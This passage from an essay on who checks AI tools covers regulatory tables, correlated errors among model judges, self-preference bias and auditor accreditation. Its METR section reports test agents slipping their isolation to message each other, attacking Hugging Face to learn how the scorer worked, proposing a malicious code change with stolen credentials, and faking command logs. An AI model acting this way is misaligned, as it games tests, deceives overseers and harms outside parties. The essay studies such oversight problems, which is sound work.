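| Scope documented? | Expected | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Explanation? | Expected, suited to the use | One option in validation | Required where applicable | No general duty |
| Version? | Expected, with exceptions | Not specified | Required in technical documents | Required |
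| Overrides? | No separate record | Not mentioned | Must be possible | No general duty |
| Monitoring? | Suggested | Encouraged | Required | Incident reports required; accuracy monitoring varies |
| Who sees the record? | Firm and regulator | Bank and examiners | Provider and authorities; operators get instructions | Manufacturer and FDA; users get the labelling |
| Binding? | Standards yes, guidance no | No | Yes, from the application dates | Law yes, guidance no |
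| Can relying parties test? | No right | No right | No right | No right |

None of the four requires operators to measure both how often reviewers accept wrong findings and how often they reject right ones. A firm could satisfy any of them with reviewers who, like Lawyer B, do worse than chance. The rules on versions mostly depend on someone noticing a change, which is difficult when the change is unannounced.

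The most important gap, shown in the last row, is that investors, borrowers and patients have no general right to submit cases to the tool whose findings affect them, although regulators can demand records and sometimes run their own tests. The parties who can see the most either have an interest in a good result or are officials who usually keep what they learn confidential.

A general right to test would have drawbacks, though. A company committing fraud could submit invented entries to its auditor's ledger tool until it learned which ones the tool didn't flag. Access can also compromise the auditor's independence. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports on guidance from November about giving audited companies insights from an auditor's technology, or access to the technology itself. The guidance doesn't ban either, but warns that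 sharing insights from technology the company lacks could look like a demonstration meant to win future work.

A narrower right would avoid most of these problems. Relying parties could be entitled to recent error rates for the version in use, measured on secret test cases by someone other than the provider or operator. An investor would then learn how often the ledger tool misses planted frauds without the audited company learning how to hide one.

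## Who should check the tool, and where checking can stop

An investor who received such error rates would have to trust whoever measured them. That party can make mistakes too, so the investor might want someone to check its work, and then someone to check that check. Written out as an argument, the problem looks like this:

1. You should trust a finding only if somebody has checked its source.
2. A check produces a finding of its own, such as "this tool catches 80% of bad contracts", so a checker is also a source.
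3. You should therefore trust a check only if somebody has checked the checker, and the same goes for whoever did that.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of checks.

The conclusion is that no finding deserves trust. Ancient Greek sceptics made much the same argument against all knowledge. The first premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that trust is all or nothing and that every source needs a separate check.

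A check can be much simpler than the work it checks. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that they are 83 and 97 by multiplying them. Similarly, a lawyer can confirm the flag on the packaging agreement by reading clause 14, and the company already had good reason to trust lawyers to read clauses before it heard of the tool. This ends the regress of checks for flags, but not for the unflagged contracts, which take much longer to check.

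Checking can also stop at an outcome that anyone can observe. If the tool clears a contract and a supplier later wins an unlimited claim under it, nobody needs an expert to see that the tool missed something. But such outcomes come late, if at all, and people can disagree about how to define them, as Epic and the Michigan researchers did about sepsis.

### Checkers that fail independently

Several imperfect checks can be enough if they fail on different cases. Suppose two tools check the 50 bad contracts and each misses 10 (20%). If their misses are independent, the second tool misses 20% of the 10 that the first missed, so two contracts (4%) get past both. If the tools share half of their misses, five contracts (10%) get past both.

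Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

> share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a joint miss rate of 10% means a correlation of 0.375.

Real language models are about that far from independent. The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which is where the title's figure comes from. With k judges and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

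> k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges like these could not raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. The judges were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the correlation could differ for contracts.

Choosing models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. That share ranged from 0.5%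 to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

By this formula, if two tools each miss 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint misses from about 10% to 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each tool's miss rate to 15% cuts them to about 7%. An operator would therefore usually do better to look for a more accurate second tool than for one whose errors are less correlated with the first tool's. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. A second check that works in a different way, such as a plain rule that lists every contract with no figure near the word "liability", may share fewer errors with a language model than another language model would.

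Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The operator asks both tools, in separate requests, whether a contract caps the buyer's liability and whether it leaves the liability uncapped. If both tools answer yes to both questions, the operator knows they share an error without reading the contract. The test can't detect a tool that is wrong but consistent. Depending on the data and the method, it revealed between 5% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted, so a clean result is weak evidence that the tools share no errors.

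The company can reasonably end the regress of checks when another reading would cost more than missing the bad contracts it is likely to find, even though it still won't be certain that none are left. Suppose a lawyer reads the 865 unflagged contracts and catches 80% of the 10 bad ones. At 20 minutes per contract, this takes about 290 hours, or 36 hours for each bad contract found. A second lawyer who fails independently would take almost as long to find 80% of the remaining two, or nearly 180 hours for each. If both lawyers tend to overlook the same clauses, the second would find fewer and spend even longer on each.

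### Models that favour their own output

A model that grades other models may also be biased towards its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for this bias using criteria that software can verify, such as whether a program passes a test. When an answer had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria for programs correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. This may be another case of correlated errors rather than favouritism, because a model that misses a bug while writing a program will probably miss it while grading the program too. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

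AI judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare answers that other models had written. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, reversing 55.4% of the paired verdicts. The models in that study are old, but *CAREBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are modestly lenient towards their own families, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds the same tendency in most of the judges it tested.

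Studies disagree on whether models favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices between a human-written and a model-written description. Models chose their own text 1.9 points more often than expected. That difference could easily be chance, but the data couldn't reliably show an effect below about three points. The models did tend to choose model-written text, whichever model wrote it. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

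*CoEval* (2026) removes favouritism by excluding any judge from the same company as the model under test. This is easy and seems worth doing, but it wouldn't remove a bias that models from all companies share. An operator that has a model grade its chatbot against human staff should be especially careful, because every available judge may favour the chatbot.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

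In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days.

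METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The three investigators couldn't read all of this, so they had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search it for patterns and pick out passages for them to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could but had to accept much of the rest without checking it.

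METR disclosed three limits of this method, the first of which was uncaught errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and METR took some time to notice. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

The analysis agents were also biased towards the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, which made the account worse. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because the other attackers had approved the change.

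Finally, METR couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had lied. It found no case of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of the agents' commands, although all the fakes METR found were small and obvious.

Hall and Thompson ask how METR could have known that its AI was telling the truth about the other AI, which is the regress argument in practice. METR partly addressed this by reading key passages itself. It could also have planted invented incidents in the transcripts to see how many its agents would report. METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people alone couldn't have done the investigation in the time available.

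The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI set the scope and could redact information that wasn't public, though METR could say whether a redaction mattered. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and Hall and Thompson report that it had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limit. METR acknowledges that, when editing the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but says it stands by its conclusions. METR's openness makes the report more credible, since few clients of an ordinary auditor learn this much about how the auditor worked.

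### Auditing the agents that audit

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) shows how easily people accept the work of auditing agents. In the study, 71 people tried to provoke harmful answers from a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged failures and a third drafted the report. The average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help. But the participants decided what counted as a success, and the agents may have influenced them. When an agent flagged a failure, participants recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

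Park and colleagues then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for a living. One said the job was now "to manage the red teaming agents" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults). The interviewees wanted to know when the attacking agent's methods had last been updated and whether its attacks were varied enough, and they wanted to rerun a successful attack after a fix. Some worried that an auditing model could have the same blind spots as the model it audits.

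From this, Park and colleagues conclude that organisations should track versions of the auditing agents and their prompts and evaluate them periodically. Otherwise, as with Li's graders, nobody could tell whether failures fell because the chatbot changed or because the auditing agent did. The recommendation doesn't depend on the four interviews, which are too few to show what practitioners in general want.

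### Who has the access, skill and incentive to check

| Checker | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model and its history, but few real outcomes | Knows the model, may not know contracts | Loses sales if it publishes faults |
| Operator | The cases, findings and overrides | Knows contracts, may not know statistics | Bought the tool to save time |
| Paid assessor | Whatever the client agrees to show | Varies, with no agreed qualification | Wants the client to come back |
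| Regulator | Can demand records | Often short of specialists | Has no product to sell, but may avoid disputes with industry |
| Independent researcher | Often only public information | Often strong on methods | Gains from publishing faults, but may need the company's cooperation |

The Michigan sepsis study worked so well partly because the researchers belonged to a hospital that used Epic's model. This gave them access to patient records, and as researchers they also had a reason to publish. Few people have both, and most outsiders have to ask for access.

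More access isn't always enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with access. But the law professor Lilian Edwards called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and evaluators who share an office with the staff may find it hard to criticise them.

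Who pays is easier to change. If the contract tool's provider hires an assessor, the assessor risks losing a client by reporting a recall of 50%. The company buying the business could hire the assessor instead, and it would want to know about the missed contracts before it signs. But it would still need the law firm's cooperation, and it would have to pay for a test that later buyers could use for free.

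### Accrediting the auditors

Without clear standards, a careless check can still be called an audit. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people who audit algorithms. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly including accreditation.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that a fixed standard would soon be out of date, that internal audits easily become a way to look safe, and that standards written by industry lack credibility. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the rules for audits, involve the people affected, and examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product. They draw on examples including accounting, aviation and nuclear power.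 The proposal seems sensible for tools that change every few months, but they acknowledge that industry has captured regulators in other fields, and it could capture this board too.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already covers part of this. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. National accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against it, and accreditation bodies review one another. Checking can reasonably stop there for questions about competence and conflicts of interest. But none of these checks, nor the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate itself, measures how many bad contracts a tool catches.

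In the US, demand for AI auditors is growing faster than the rules for them. In July, Illinois passed a law that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the profession the law describes doesn't exist. In September, California passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). According to the California State Senate, SB 813 is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January.

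A White House accord of 29 September commits AI developers to outside assessments of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

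Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by a commercial auditor, openly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Both may well be right, since buyers who can't judge an audit's quality will tend to choose the cheapest. But strict entry rules can also keep out university researchers and small nonprofits, who have less reason to please the companies they assess. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

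A register or standards board could rely less on credentials by testing the auditors. It could give each auditor a tool with faults it had planted, then publish how many of them the auditor found and how many faults the auditor reported that didn't exist. As with tools, a low score would be stronger evidence that an auditor is bad than a high score would be that one is good. The register or board wouldn't need another expert to tell whether an auditor had missed a planted fault, because it would know where it had planted them.
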